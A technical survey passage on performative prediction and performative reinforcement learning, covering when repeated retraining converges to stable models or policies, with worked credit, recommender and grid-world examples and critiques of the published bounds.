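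Without strong convexity, retraining may never settle, even if people hardly react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues consider a loss of $\beta y\theta$ with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1 and an outcome $y = \varepsilon\theta$. The loss is linear in $\theta$, so unless $y$ is 0, the best model is at one end of the range. If the current model is positive, $y$ is positive and the best model is $-1$. Deploying that makes $y$ negative, and the best model becomes 1. Retraining then alternates between the two ends forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is, although the model 0 is stable. In ordinary learning, a loss that is convex but not strongly convex may slow the search for the best model, but it doesn't prevent the learner from finding one.

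The smoothness condition rules out losses whose gradient jumps when the data change slightly. In the counterexample, the loss has a kink and a large weight on the kinked part, and retraining alternates between 2 and $-1/(2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity. The second value is $-5$ when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and moves further from 2 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so a weaker reaction makes the swings wider. The sensitivity condition rules out abrupt reactions. With such reactions a stable model may not exist, as in the election where the winner's chance drops at a certain forecast.

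A bank that cannot change how people react can still change its loss. Adding a regulariser $\tfrac12\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ raises $\alpha$ by $\lambda$ without changing how the gradient depends on the data, so a large enough $\lambda$ satisfies the condition for any sensitivity. However, a model that is stable for the regularised loss can forecast badly. In the third row of the table, $\lambda = 1$ turns the retraining rule into $\theta \to 0.5 + 0.75\,\theta$, which converges to 2, but a forecast of 2 leads to an average outcome of 4. When people react less strongly, the bank can use a weaker regulariser, and Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which the resulting stable model has nearly the lowest loss possible.

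### Loan applicants who adjust their features

Perdomo and colleagues also ran the procedure on a simulated bank, using 18,357 applicants from a public credit data set, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Each applicant had ten features and could change three of them: the share of available credit used, the number of open credit lines, and the number of real estate loans. The bank fits a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default.

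Each applicant wants a low score but pays a cost of $\|x'-x\|^2/(2\varepsilon)$ for changing the features from $x$ to $x'$. The applicant's best reply is

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$$

for the three changeable features. If the bank treats many open credit lines as a bad sign, everybody closes some, and the more weight the bank gives to them, the more they close. Everyone shifts by the same amount from the original data, and the shift has no effect on who defaults. The distribution map therefore has sensitivity $\varepsilon$.

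The experiments used sensitivities of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was too large. In a version with only two features, both changeable, the models converged to a point near the performative optimum at the low setting. They jumped back and forth at the high setting.

The theorem covers only the lowest of the four values of the sensitivity $\varepsilon$, 0.01. The regulariser gives $\alpha \approx 0.054$ and the authors calculate that $\beta$ is at least 2, so the guarantee holds only up to a sensitivity of at most about 0.027. Applicants barely react at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The features were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so a weight of 1 on a feature moves each applicant by a hundredth of a standard deviation.

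In practice, retraining was much more robust than the bound implies. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the same simulator with $\varepsilon = 100$, where a weight of only 0.1 shifts everybody by ten standard deviations. Retraining still converged to the stable model they needed for reference, although $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$ was around 10,000. This is probably because $\alpha$ was calculated from the regulariser's curvature alone, while the logistic loss on real data adds some more. The bound also assumes that every shift in the data changes the gradient in the most harmful direction. Both simulations assume how applicants behave, so they test how loose the bound is but provide no evidence about how real borrowers respond.

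### One gradient step at a time

So far we have assumed that the bank finds the exact optimum for the whole population in every round, but a real bank has only a sample. Perdomo and colleagues extended their theorem to samples, but the extension requires a number of applicants per round that grows like $1/(\varepsilon\delta)^m$, where $\delta$ is the desired distance from the stable model and $m$ is the number of dimensions in a data point. With ten features and an outcome, $m$ is 11, so if $\varepsilon\delta = 0.1$, the bank would need roughly a hundred billion applicants per round.

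Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this requirement by using stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on one data point. In their setting the learner also has to decide when to deploy. Under greedy deploy, the bank releases the updated model after every applicant. Under lazy deploy, it keeps the released model fixed while it updates a private copy many times on the data that the released model attracts, and then releases the copy. Lazy deploy with long intervals between releases comes close to full retraining.

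Both schedules converge under the old condition, $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha < 1$. With greedy deploy, the average squared distance from the stable model after $k$ steps shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(\alpha - \varepsilon\beta)^2\, k}$$

once $k$ is large. The formula for ordinary learning has $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha - \varepsilon\beta$, so people's reactions use up part of the curvature that makes learning fast. For $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and a sensitivity of 0.9, the bound requires a hundred times as many steps as it would if nobody reacted.

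Lazy deploy needs fewer deployments than greedy deploy but more data. Suppose the number of applicants between deployments grows with the square of the round number, and the bank wants a squared error of 0.0001. Ignoring constants, greedy deploy needs about 10,000 applicants and as many deployments, while lazy deploy needs about a million applicants but only 100 deployments. Lazy deploy is more realistic for most companies, because each release takes engineering work and forces users to adapt again.

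The experiments agreed with the bounds. In a noisy version of the mean-estimation example, greedy deploy did better when reactions were weak, and lazy deploy did better when they were strong. The same happened in the credit simulator, where greedy deploy was ahead at a sensitivity of 0.001 and lazy deploy was far ahead at 100. However, the result at 100 lies well outside the guarantee, and the experimenters had adjusted the step sizes by trial and error.

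Perdomo and colleagues had left open whether reactions must be weaker for gradient descent to converge than for full retraining. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that both have the same worst-case threshold, $\alpha/\beta$. The two can still behave differently on a particular problem. In the last row of the table, where outcomes move against the forecast, a gradient step one fifth of the way towards the observed average gives 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching the stable forecast of 0.4. Small steps prevent overshooting here, but they don't help in the third row, where the forecasts diverge at any step size because raising the forecast raises the outcome by even more.

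All these results assume that the same model always produces the same data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies a setting where the stable model moves over time. Its bound for lazy deploy includes the total distance the stable model has moved. For greedy deploy, the average regret per round tends to zero if the movement shrinks faster than $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, but seasonal change does not meet this condition.

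### Training on old data as well

Plain retraining discards all data from earlier deployments. Khorsandi and colleagues study what a learner can gain by keeping it. Their affine risk minimisers train on a weighted combination of the data sets from all previous rounds, with weights that add up to 1. The simplest version averages the last two data sets. The stable models are the same as under plain retraining, and only the path towards them changes.

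In the fourth row of the table, averaging the last two data sets turns a growing oscillation into a shrinking one, because the older data come from the opposite side of the swing and partly cancel the overshoot. The forecasts become 0, 1, 0.25, 0.06, 0.77, 0.38 and so on, around the stable value of 0.4. Where outcomes follow the forecast, as in the first row, averaging only slows convergence. In the long run, the distance from the stable value is multiplied by about 0.64 each round, compared with 0.5 when using the latest data alone.

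Khorsandi and colleagues prove that the two-round average gives a modest gain in general. The quantity that must stay below 1 for plain retraining can rise to about 1.155. Their proof uses different assumptions from the original theorem, adapted from *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* by Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel. A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters, so the original theorem does not apply. The new assumptions require the loss to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is for any model. However, the reaction is now measured by the chi-squared divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same data point. This can be a stricter measure than the Wasserstein distance. If every applicant in a finite data set shifts slightly, the Wasserstein distance is tiny, but the divergence can be infinite because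 the new data points had no probability before. The theorem also requires that any average of two available predictors is available too, which is not generally true of networks of a fixed size.

Under the original assumptions, reusing old data can speed up convergence only so much. Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem with very many parameters in which each deployment reveals the effect of only one more of them. However the learner weights the data, the error on this problem cannot shrink faster than by a factor of $\varepsilon\beta/(2\alpha)$ per round. Plain retraining guarantees a factor of $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$, so in the worst case reusing old data can at most halve it.

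They also tested the idea on credit data, with a different model of how applicants react. The higher an applicant's predicted risk, the more likely the simulator was to resample their changeable features. Across 500 runs per method, training on the last two data sets instead of one cut the change in loss after each deployment by almost half, especially in early rounds. Adding more past data sets helped less and less, while memory and computing time grew in proportion to the number used. This measure somewhat favours using more data sets, because a model that changes slowly also changes its population less from one round to the next, even if it is still far from the stable point.

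## Retraining a policy when rewards and transitions both shift

Retraining a predictor converges if people react weakly enough compared with the curvature of the loss. To extend this result to policies, Mandal and colleagues had to account for deployment changing which patterns of behaviour a policy can produce. If viewers start leaving a video service sooner, for example, no policy can now produce some of the patterns that were possible before. The bank in the credit example does not have this difficulty, because it picks each new model from the same range of parameter values however applicants react.

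### Policies as patterns of visits

The proof for predictors requires a strongly convex loss, or equivalently a strongly concave objective. A policy's return is not generally concave in its action probabilities, because the probabilities of successive actions multiply. Mandal and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted number of times that it visits each state and takes each action there:

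$$d(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{1}\{s_k=s,\ a_k=a\}\Big]$$

The entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The return is the sum of $d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so it is linear in $d$. To get the policy back, divide $d(s,a)$ by the total number of visits to $s$. (In states without visits, the policy picks an action uniformly at random.)

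Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the visits to a state have to match the arrivals there. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and the current environment has rewards $r_t$ and transition probabilities $P_t$, the best policy solves a linear programme:

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r_t(s,a)\,d(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a d(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s',a'} P_t(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')=\rho(s)\ \text{ for every } s$$

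The rewards appear in the objective and the transition probabilities appear in the constraints, so changing the transitions changes the set of achievable occupancy measures.

Suppose a viewer is either watching or gone, viewers who leave never return, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If viewers leave with probability 0.1 after any clip, the discounted number of clips is $1/(1-0.9\times0.9)\approx 5.26$. The service can divide this total between clips $a$ and $b$ in any way. If a new policy annoys viewers and raises the probability of leaving to 0.2, the total falls to 3.57, so none of the previously achievable occupancy measures can still be achieved.

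The second step of the proof for predictors holds a retrained model fixed and changes the data. This step fails for a policy when transitions shift, because the old optimum can be unachievable in the new environment, and the optimality conditions then no longer apply to it.

### Why a stable policy exists

As with predictors, the theory needs a limit on how abruptly the environment can react. Mandal and colleagues assume that, whenever two policies have different occupancy measures $d$ and $d'$,

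$$\frac{\|r_d-r_{d'}\|_2}{\|d-d'\|_2}\le\varepsilon_r\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\|P_d-P_{d'}\|_2}{\|d-d'\|_2}\le\varepsilon_p$$

where $r_d$ and $P_d$ are the rewards and transitions that the policy belonging to $d$ brings about. Because the denominators measure differences in visits, the environment may hardly react to what a policy would do in states it rarely reaches. That is plausible for viewers, who respond to what they have seen. It is less plausible for pedestrians who step in front of a self-driving car because they know that it would brake.

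A stable occupancy measure solves the linear programme for the environment it produces. Mandal and colleagues prove that one exists using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to cases where the best response is a set of points instead of a single point. Let $\phi(d)$ be the set of optimal occupancy measures in the environment that $d$ produces. The theorem guarantees that some $d$ belongs to $\phi(d)$, but it requires each $\phi(d)$ to contain at least one point and to be convex, so that any weighted average of two optimal solutions is also optimal. It also requires that when a sequence of environments approaches a limit, the limit of their optimal solutions is optimal in the limiting environment.

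The argument uses occupancy measures because of the convexity condition. Suppose going left and going right from the start are equally good. One optimal policy goes left and would play badly on the right, which it never visits, and another does the reverse. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that goes each way half the time and then plays badly half the time. The policy we get by averaging their occupancy measures also goes each way half the time, but it plays well on both sides, because all the visits to each side come from the policy that plays well there. The third condition follows from the sensitivity assumption, which makes the environment a continuous function of $d$. Any finite sensitivity is enough, so a stable policy exists even when people react very strongly.

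### Adding a penalty

Retraining may still fail to reach a stable policy. Suppose there is a single state and two clips, $a$ and $b$, and viewers tire of whichever clip they see more often. If the deployed policy plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, then the reward is $\tfrac12-0.1\,\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12-0.1\,(1-\theta)$ for $b$. Playing each half the time is stable. But if the service starts at $\theta=0.6$, $b$ has the higher reward, so retraining switches to $b$ entirely. Then $a$ has the higher reward, so retraining switches to $a$ entirely, and the policy alternates forever. As with a linear loss for predictors, even a tiny difference in reward moves the solution to an extreme.

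Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$. In each round the learner deploys the current policy, observes $r_t$ and $P_t$, and solves

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\Big(r_t(s,a)\,d(s,a)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,d(s,a)^2\Big)$$

under the same constraints as before. It then converts the solution into the next policy. In the two-clip example with $\gamma=0.9$, the penalty turns the retraining rule into

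$$\theta_{t+1}-\tfrac12=-\frac{0.01}{\lambda}\left(\theta_t-\tfrac12\right)$$

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0.02$, the distance from one half shrinks by half in every round. With $\lambda=0.005$ it doubles until the service is again alternating between the two clips.

Here only the rewards respond to the deployed policy, so the set of achievable occupancy measures stays the same and the theorem for predictors still applies. The objective's curvature is $\lambda$, and its gradient changes one for one with the rewards, so retraining converges whenever $\lambda>\varepsilon_r$. In the example $\varepsilon_r$ is 0.01, and convergence begins at exactly that value of $\lambda$.

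### Moving to the dual problem

When transitions respond too, Mandal and colleagues turn to the dual problem. They attach a price $h(s)$ to each state's constraint and let the learner violate the constraint at that price. For given prices, the best occupancy measure is

$$d(s,a)=\frac1\lambda\Big(r_t(s,a)-h(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big)$$

Both the formula and the proof omit the requirement that $d$ can't be negative. The dual problem is to find the prices at which this solution satisfies all the constraints. Prices can be any real numbers, whatever the transition probabilities are, so the changing environment now alters only the function to be minimised. The earlier argument can therefore be used again, as follows, with $S$ states and $A$ actions.

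1. The dual function is strongly convex in the prices, with constant $A(1-\gamma)^2/\lambda$.
2. If two deployed occupancy measures are close, sensitivity makes their rewards and transitions close. The gradient of the dual function then differs little between the two environments, and by strong convexity the two sets of optimal prices are close as well.
3. The formula above converts close prices, rewards and transitions back into close occupancy measures.

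Multiplying the constants from these steps gives the factor by which each round shrinks the distance to the stable point:

$$\mu=\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{\lambda\,(1-\gamma)^4}$$

The theorem states that retraining converges to a stable point of the penalised problem if $\mu<1$, that is, if

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

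With $\lambda$ at twice this threshold and $\gamma=0.9$, about 30 rounds are enough to come within a distance of 0.01.

The proof's treatment of transitions has a weak point, at least in the February 2023 version. In step 2, the effect of a change in transitions is proportional to the size of the dual variables, so the proof needs a bound on them. It uses $3S/(1-\gamma)^2$ for every $\lambda$, which is 300 when $S=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. But the problem with one state and two actions can be solved directly, and for the same $\gamma$ its dual variable grows to about $50\lambda$ in size, which exceeds the bound once $\lambda$ is above about 6.

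There is also a more basic reason to doubt that a large enough penalty can always compensate for how the transitions respond. As $\lambda$ grows, the rewards matter less, and the solution approaches the achievable occupancy measure with the smallest sum of squares. That measure depends on $P_t$, so it still moves whenever the transitions do.

### The size of the penalty

With ten states, $\gamma=0.9$ and both sensitivities equal to 0.01, the factor $12\,S^{3/2}$ is about 379, the bracket is 0.52, and $(1-\gamma)^4$ is 0.0001, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 2 million. For comparison, the total discounted reward is at most 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

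The condition is meant to be sufficient but is far from necessary. Even if transitions don't respond to the deployed policy, the formula requires $\lambda$ to exceed about 76,000, whereas the argument for a fixed set of occupancy measures requires only $\lambda>0.01$. Much of the excess comes from the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ and from multiplying worst-case estimates together in the proof.

With the penalty set at 2 million, rewards have almost no effect on the learned policy. With four actions there are 40 state-action pairs. A policy that visited them all equally would incur a penalty of 2.5 million, and one that spent all its time on a single pair would incur 100 million. A difference of at most 10 in reward is negligible by comparison, so the learner spreads its visits as evenly as the transitions allow. For given transitions, no change in the rewards within their range can move its occupancy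 measure by more than about 0.000003. A recommender trained this way would be stable mainly because viewers' preferences had almost no effect on it.

Mandal and colleagues also ask how stable the resulting policy is when the penalty no longer counts. The squared entries of an occupancy measure add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the penalty never exceeds $\lambda/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$. In the environment that the policy has brought about, no rival can therefore have a return that is higher by more than this amount. Inserting the threshold for $\lambda$ gives

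$$\text{gain from switching}\ \le\ \frac{6\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^6}$$

The policy is approximately stable for the original objective in the sense that the bound goes to zero as the sensitivities do. In the example, however, the bound is about 100 million, while no policy can earn more than 10. Both sensitivities would have to be about one ten-billionth for the bound to fall to 1.

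The first half of this argument is more useful than the second because it holds for any $\lambda$ at which retraining settles. For example, if a service's policy settles at $\lambda=0.01$ with $\gamma=0.9$, no other policy would outperform it by more than 0.5 in the current environment.

### One gradient step per deployment

A learner may not want to solve the whole problem in each round. In the gradient version, it instead moves the current occupancy measure a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the penalised objective. The updated measure usually violates the new constraints, so the learner replaces it with the nearest occupancy measure achievable under $P_t$. Predictors with unrestricted parameters don't need this correction.

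The convergence theorem for this version sets $\eta=1/\lambda$. At that step size the two methods coincide. The current occupancy measure cancels out of the update, which lands on $r_t/\lambda$, and the achievable point nearest to $r_t/\lambda$ is also the solution of the full penalised problem. The second theorem therefore gives another sufficient condition for full retraining. It requires

$$\lambda\ge\max\Big\{4\varepsilon_r,\ 2S,\ \frac{20\gamma^2S^{3/2}(\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big\}\quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon_p<\min\Big\{\frac{\gamma S}{3},\ \frac{(1-\gamma)^4}{100\gamma^3S}\Big\}$$

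In the example, $\lambda$ now has to reach only about 1,000 instead of 2 million. But the transition sensitivity must stay below 0.00000014, and no choice of $\lambda$ relaxes this limit. This fits the suspicion that a penalty can't control how the transitions respond.

### Learning from the logs of one policy

So far the learner has known the new rewards and transitions exactly. In practice it has only the logs of the policy it deployed, which contain no information about actions that policy never took. Mandal and colleagues therefore use a standard assumption from offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning a good policy from another policy's logs. They assume that the best policy for the new environment visits no state-action pair more than $B$ times as often as the deployed policy does, for some number $B$. If the best policy would show cooking clips to newcomers in 50% of all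 steps and the deployed policy does so in 1%, $B$ is at least 50. The logs may still lack pairs that the best policy never visits.

The learner then estimates the Lagrangian, the function that combines the objective with the priced constraints, and looks for its saddle point. At this point no change in $d$ raises the function and no change in the prices lowers it. To come within a distance $\delta$ of the stable point with high probability, the learner needs a number of samples per round that grows like

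$$\frac{A^2B^2}{\delta^4\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms. Halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. With four actions, $B=10$, $\delta=0.1$ and the sensitivities above, the expression comes to about 60 million per round.

The requirement grows as people react less, because the theorem sets $\lambda$ in proportion to the sensitivities. A weaker reaction therefore means a weaker penalty, which makes the optimum harder to locate from noisy data.

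### Two agents in a grid world

Mandal and colleagues tested all these methods in a simulated grid in which several agents steer one character to a goal. The learner, or principal, proposes a direction for each move. If a majority of the other agents, the followers, intervene, the character moves in the direction they choose instead. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward on ordinary cells, 0.02 on slightly worse ones and 0.5 on hazardous ones. An intervention subtracts 0.05, and reaching the goal adds 1.

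The followers see a distorted map, on which each cell other than the goal has a 30% chance of being redrawn as a random type, so they may override sensible moves. After every deployment, they work out how good each of their actions would be against the new policy and average these values. They then choose by a softmax rule, which gives better actions a higher probability, with a sharpness parameter that sets how strongly those actions are favoured. Together the followers act as a single second agent, and to the principal they are part of the environment.

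The convergence experiments used $\gamma=0.9$ and ran for 1,000 rounds. With $\lambda=1$, full retraining converged when the followers responded smoothly to the principal's policy. It did not converge at a sharpness of 200, where a small change in that policy can reverse the followers' choices. At a sharpness of 10, it converged only when $\lambda$ was large enough, and it converged faster as $\lambda$ increased. The gradient version converged with small steps, diverged with large ones, and was fastest with steps close to $1/\lambda$.

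When the principal had access only to sampled trajectories of up to 100 moves, its policies ended up in a neighbourhood of the stable point, and more trajectories made the neighbourhood smaller. With 500 or 1,000 trajectories per round, solving for the saddle point directly gave better results than estimating the rewards and transitions and then retraining on the estimates.

These experiments match the theory on the direction of each effect, but they also confirm that its constants are loose. For $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, even a world with only ten states would meet the theorem's condition only if $2\varepsilon_r+50\varepsilon_p$ were below about 0.0000003. Followers who can redirect the character almost certainly react more strongly than that. In the runs that Mandal and colleagues illustrate, the followers were still overriding the principal in some cells after the policies had converged.

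### Many states described by features

A real recommender has too many states to list in a table. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the theory to models that describe each state-action pair by $D$ known features, such as a clip's length and how well it matches the viewer's history. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features, and deploying a policy changes the coefficients. The penalty applies to the discounted sum of the features rather than to the visits.

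Two different occupancy measures can have the same sum of features, so the penalised objective is no longer strongly concave in $d$, and the dual problem need not be strongly convex. Mandal and Radanović replace that part of the proof with a recurrence that bounds each round's distance from the stable point by the distances in the previous two rounds. They also assume that different achievable occupancy measures have clearly different features.

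That assumption is more restrictive than it looks. A policy can choose its action probabilities separately in every state, so if every state is visited, occupancy measures can vary in $S(A-1)$ independent ways. The model needs at least $S(A-1)$ features to distinguish them all. With two actions, that means at least as many features as states, although the purpose of a linear model is to use far fewer.

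The new proof also improves the result for the tabular setting, which is the linear model with one feature per state-action pair. The table below compares the conditions for ten states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and sensitivities of 0.01, using the constants that Mandal and Radanović choose for this setting.

| Convergence result | λ must be at least about | ε_p must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, original proof | 2,000,000 | no limit stated |
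| Gradient step of size 1/λ | 1,000 | 0.00000014 |
| Linear model, applied to a table | 6 | 0.00009 |

With a penalty of 6, rewards would still meaningfully influence the policy. But the theorem would not apply, because a transition sensitivity of 0.01 is about a hundred times too high. If the sensitivity fell to 0.00008, the required $\lambda$ would fall to about 0.08, but the bound on the gain from switching policies would still be about 150, far above the maximum return of 10.

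For learning from logs, Mandal and Radanović replace the condition on individual state-action pairs with one on features, which requires the logs to vary enough in the directions that matter for the best policy. The number of samples per round then grows like $D^5/((1-\gamma)^2\delta^4)$, with no explicit dependence on the number of states. The number of states still enters through $D$, though, because of how many features the other assumption requires.

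### When some of the data are false

People can also tamper with the logs. A seller might run hundreds of fake accounts to make a product look popular, and each retraining would build on the fake data. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic let an adversary replace the reward and the next state in a fraction $q$ of the data points. False rewards can be arbitrarily large, so a single one can distort an average by any amount.

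Their method also searches for the saddle point of the Lagrangian, but it estimates one of the two gradients in a way that resists outliers. For each entry of that gradient, it keeps the fraction $1-q$ of the sampled values closest to their median and averages them. If the values are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1,000 and $q$ is 20%, the ordinary average is about 201 and the robust average is 1.5. The other gradient does not involve rewards and cannot take extreme values, so ordinary averaging is good enough.

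The coverage assumption is stronger than before, because every state-action pair must appear in the data, including those the best policy would avoid. The method therefore adds a small constant to every entry of the occupancy measure before converting it into a policy, so that the policy occasionally takes every action. The transitions must still make every state reachable.

Pollatos and colleagues keep the sensitivity assumption and prove that retraining ends up near a stable point instead of converging to it exactly. The part of the remaining distance that comes from corruption grows in proportion to $\sqrt q$, where $q$ is the share of false data, so it doubles when $q$ rises from 1% to 4%. More data do not remove this part, and whether a better method could reduce it further is an open question.

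The experiments used an 8-by-8 grid where a cell's reward was lower the more the previous policy had visited it. With 1% of the data corrupted, the policies trained with ordinary averaging kept fluctuating, and the fluctuations grew with the size of the false rewards, which averaged 10, 100 or 1,000. The robust version was almost unaffected. When the false rewards stayed at about 15 and their share rose from 0.5% to 10%, both versions got worse.

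In this grid the transitions are fixed and $\varepsilon_r$ is 4, so the simple condition for fixed transitions would require $\lambda>4$. The experiments used $\lambda=0.001$. They show how false data affect retraining, but none of the convergence guarantees described here apply to them.

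## Environments that respond slowly or remember past policies

The convergence results so far assume that people have finished reacting to a policy before the learner collects its data. This assumption fits habits and tastes poorly, because they form through repeated exposure and take time to fade. When a bank changes its credit model, some groups of applicants also find out and adapt sooner than others, as Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) point out in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*. The applicants therefore keep changing for a while even if the bank leaves the new model alone.

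Brown and colleagues replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the present population as well as the deployed model and returns the next population. In one of their examples, a fraction $\kappa$ of the population switches in each round to the response that the current model calls for, and everyone else stays the same:

$$d_t = (1-\kappa)\,d_{t-1} + \kappa\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$$

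With $\kappa = 1$, this is the original framework.

### A taste that takes time to form

Let $x$ be the share of viewing time that viewers would like to spend on cooking clips, and $\theta$ the share of cooking clips that the service shows them. The service does best when the two match, so retraining sets $\theta$ to the latest $x$ in the logs. Showing a share $\theta$ pulls the taste towards a target of $0.2 + 0.6\,\theta$, and in each period $x$ closes a fifth of its distance to the target:

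$$x_t = x_{t-1} + 0.2\,\big(0.2 + 0.6\,\theta_t - x_{t-1}\big)$$

Suppose the service has never shown cooking clips, so $x = 0.2$, and now shows nothing else. If it continued, $x$ would eventually reach 0.8. The table compares a learner that retrains after every period with one that waits ten periods before retraining.

| Period | Retrains at once: θ deployed | Retrains at once: x in the logs | Waits: θ deployed | Waits: x in the logs |
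|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.320 | 1.000 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.334 | 1.000 | 0.416 |
| 3 | 0.334 | 0.348 | 1.000 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 0.360 | 0.371 | 1.000 | 0.603 |
| 10 | 0.408 | 0.415 | 1.000 | 0.736 |

The first learner's logs show only a fifth of the effect that an all-cooking feed would eventually have. From period 2 to period 3 the taste moves by only 0.014, even though it is still 0.15 away from the stable value of 0.5. When an environment reacts slowly, small changes between successive policies are weak evidence that retraining is close to a stable point.

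Both learners come within 0.01 of the stable value. The first takes 36 periods and 35 retrainings, and the second takes 90 periods but only 8 retrainings. Which schedule is better depends on whether it is more important to save time or to retrain less often.

A stable point now consists of a policy and an environment such that the policy is optimal for the environment and the environment stays the same while the policy is deployed. In the example, the stable point is $\theta = x = 0.5$. If the service deployed $\theta = 0.5$ while the taste was still 0.2, the taste in the next logs would be 0.26, and a learner that retrained immediately would abandon the stable policy.

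### How much memory retraining can tolerate

To prove convergence, Brown and colleagues use a single number $\varepsilon$ to limit both how strongly the next population depends on the present one and how strongly it depends on the model. With a loss of strong convexity $\alpha$ and smoothness $\beta$, retraining after every round converges if

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right) < 1$$

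The original condition was only $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha < 1$. They show with an example that the stricter condition is needed. Let the outcome be $y_t = 1 + \varepsilon y_{t-1} + \varepsilon\theta_t$ and let the learner minimise squared error, so that $\alpha = \beta$. Each round of retraining multiplies the change in the forecast by $2\varepsilon$, so the forecasts diverge once $\varepsilon$ exceeds ½. Waiting for the outcome to settle before retraining doesn't prevent this. If the forecast stays at $\theta$, the outcome settles at $(1+\varepsilon\theta)/(1-\varepsilon)$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.6$ a one-unit change in the forecast eventually changes the outcome by 1.5 units.

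But using one number for both kinds of dependence makes the condition too strict for slow environments. When $\alpha = \beta$, the condition requires any difference left over from the population's past to shrink by more than half in each round. In the example, taste keeps 80% of such a difference, so it doesn't meet the condition even though retraining converges.

Rank and colleagues separate the two effects when they extend the model to policies. The next rewards and transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy and on the current ones. Let $\varepsilon$ again measure how much a change of policy alters the next environment, and let $m$ measure memory. If two copies of the environment differ and the same policy runs in both, at most a fraction $m$ of the difference remains after each round. Rank and colleagues write $\iota$ for our $\varepsilon$ and $\epsilon$ for our $m$. In the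 taste example, $\varepsilon = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ and $m = 0.8$.

If $m < 1$, an environment under a constant policy converges to a limit that does not depend on its starting point. The function from policies to these limits serves as the environment map, so the earlier definitions of stable and optimal policies still apply. The long-run sensitivity is at most $\varepsilon/(1-m)$, which is 0.6 in the example. An environment that reacts only slightly in each round can therefore still react strongly over many rounds.

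### Three retraining schedules

Rank and colleagues use the same quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$ as Mandal and colleagues and compare three procedures.

1. Repeated retraining updates the policy after every deployment, as before.
2. Delayed repeated retraining, adapted from Brown and colleagues, deploys the same policy $k$ times and then retrains on data from the last deployment only.
3. Mixed delayed repeated retraining also deploys the same policy $k$ times, but then retrains on data from all $k$ deployments. Each deployment contributes $v$ times as many samples as the one before it, for some $v > 1$, so recent data count most.

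Mixing data from several periods gives the learner more samples but a less accurate picture of the final environment. In the taste example, after ten periods of cooking clips, the value in the last period's logs is 0.736, and the long-run value is 0.8. A plain average over the ten periods gives 0.586, while weights that grow by a factor of $v = 1.5$ each period give 0.690. With those weights, the last period supplies about a third of the data, so the learner can use nearly three times as many samples as the last period alone provides.

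For a learner that knows the environment exactly, the theorems require

$$\lambda > \frac{C}{1-m}\ \text{ for repeated retraining}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda > \frac{2\varepsilon C}{1-m}\ \text{ for delayed retraining}$$

where $C$ depends on the number of states and the discount factor. With ten states and $\gamma = 0.9$, $C$ is about 136 million. For $m = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two thresholds are about 1.4 billion and 2.7 million. Rank and colleagues conclude that waiting allows a much weaker penalty when the environment depends only weakly on the policy.

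This advantage seems to come from the proof, however. The same estimates give a better condition for repeated retraining. After each deployment, the environment's distance from the stable one is at most $m$ times the old distance plus $\varepsilon$ times the policy's distance from the stable policy. Retraining then puts the new policy at a distance of at most $C/\lambda$ times the environment's. Together, these bounds multiply the environment's distance in each round by at most

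$$m + \frac{\varepsilon C}{\lambda}$$

This is below 1 whenever $\lambda > \varepsilon C/(1-m)$, or about 1.4 million in the example, which is even lower than the published threshold for waiting. (All these numbers inherit the loose constants of Mandal and colleagues, along with their doubtful bound on the dual variables.)

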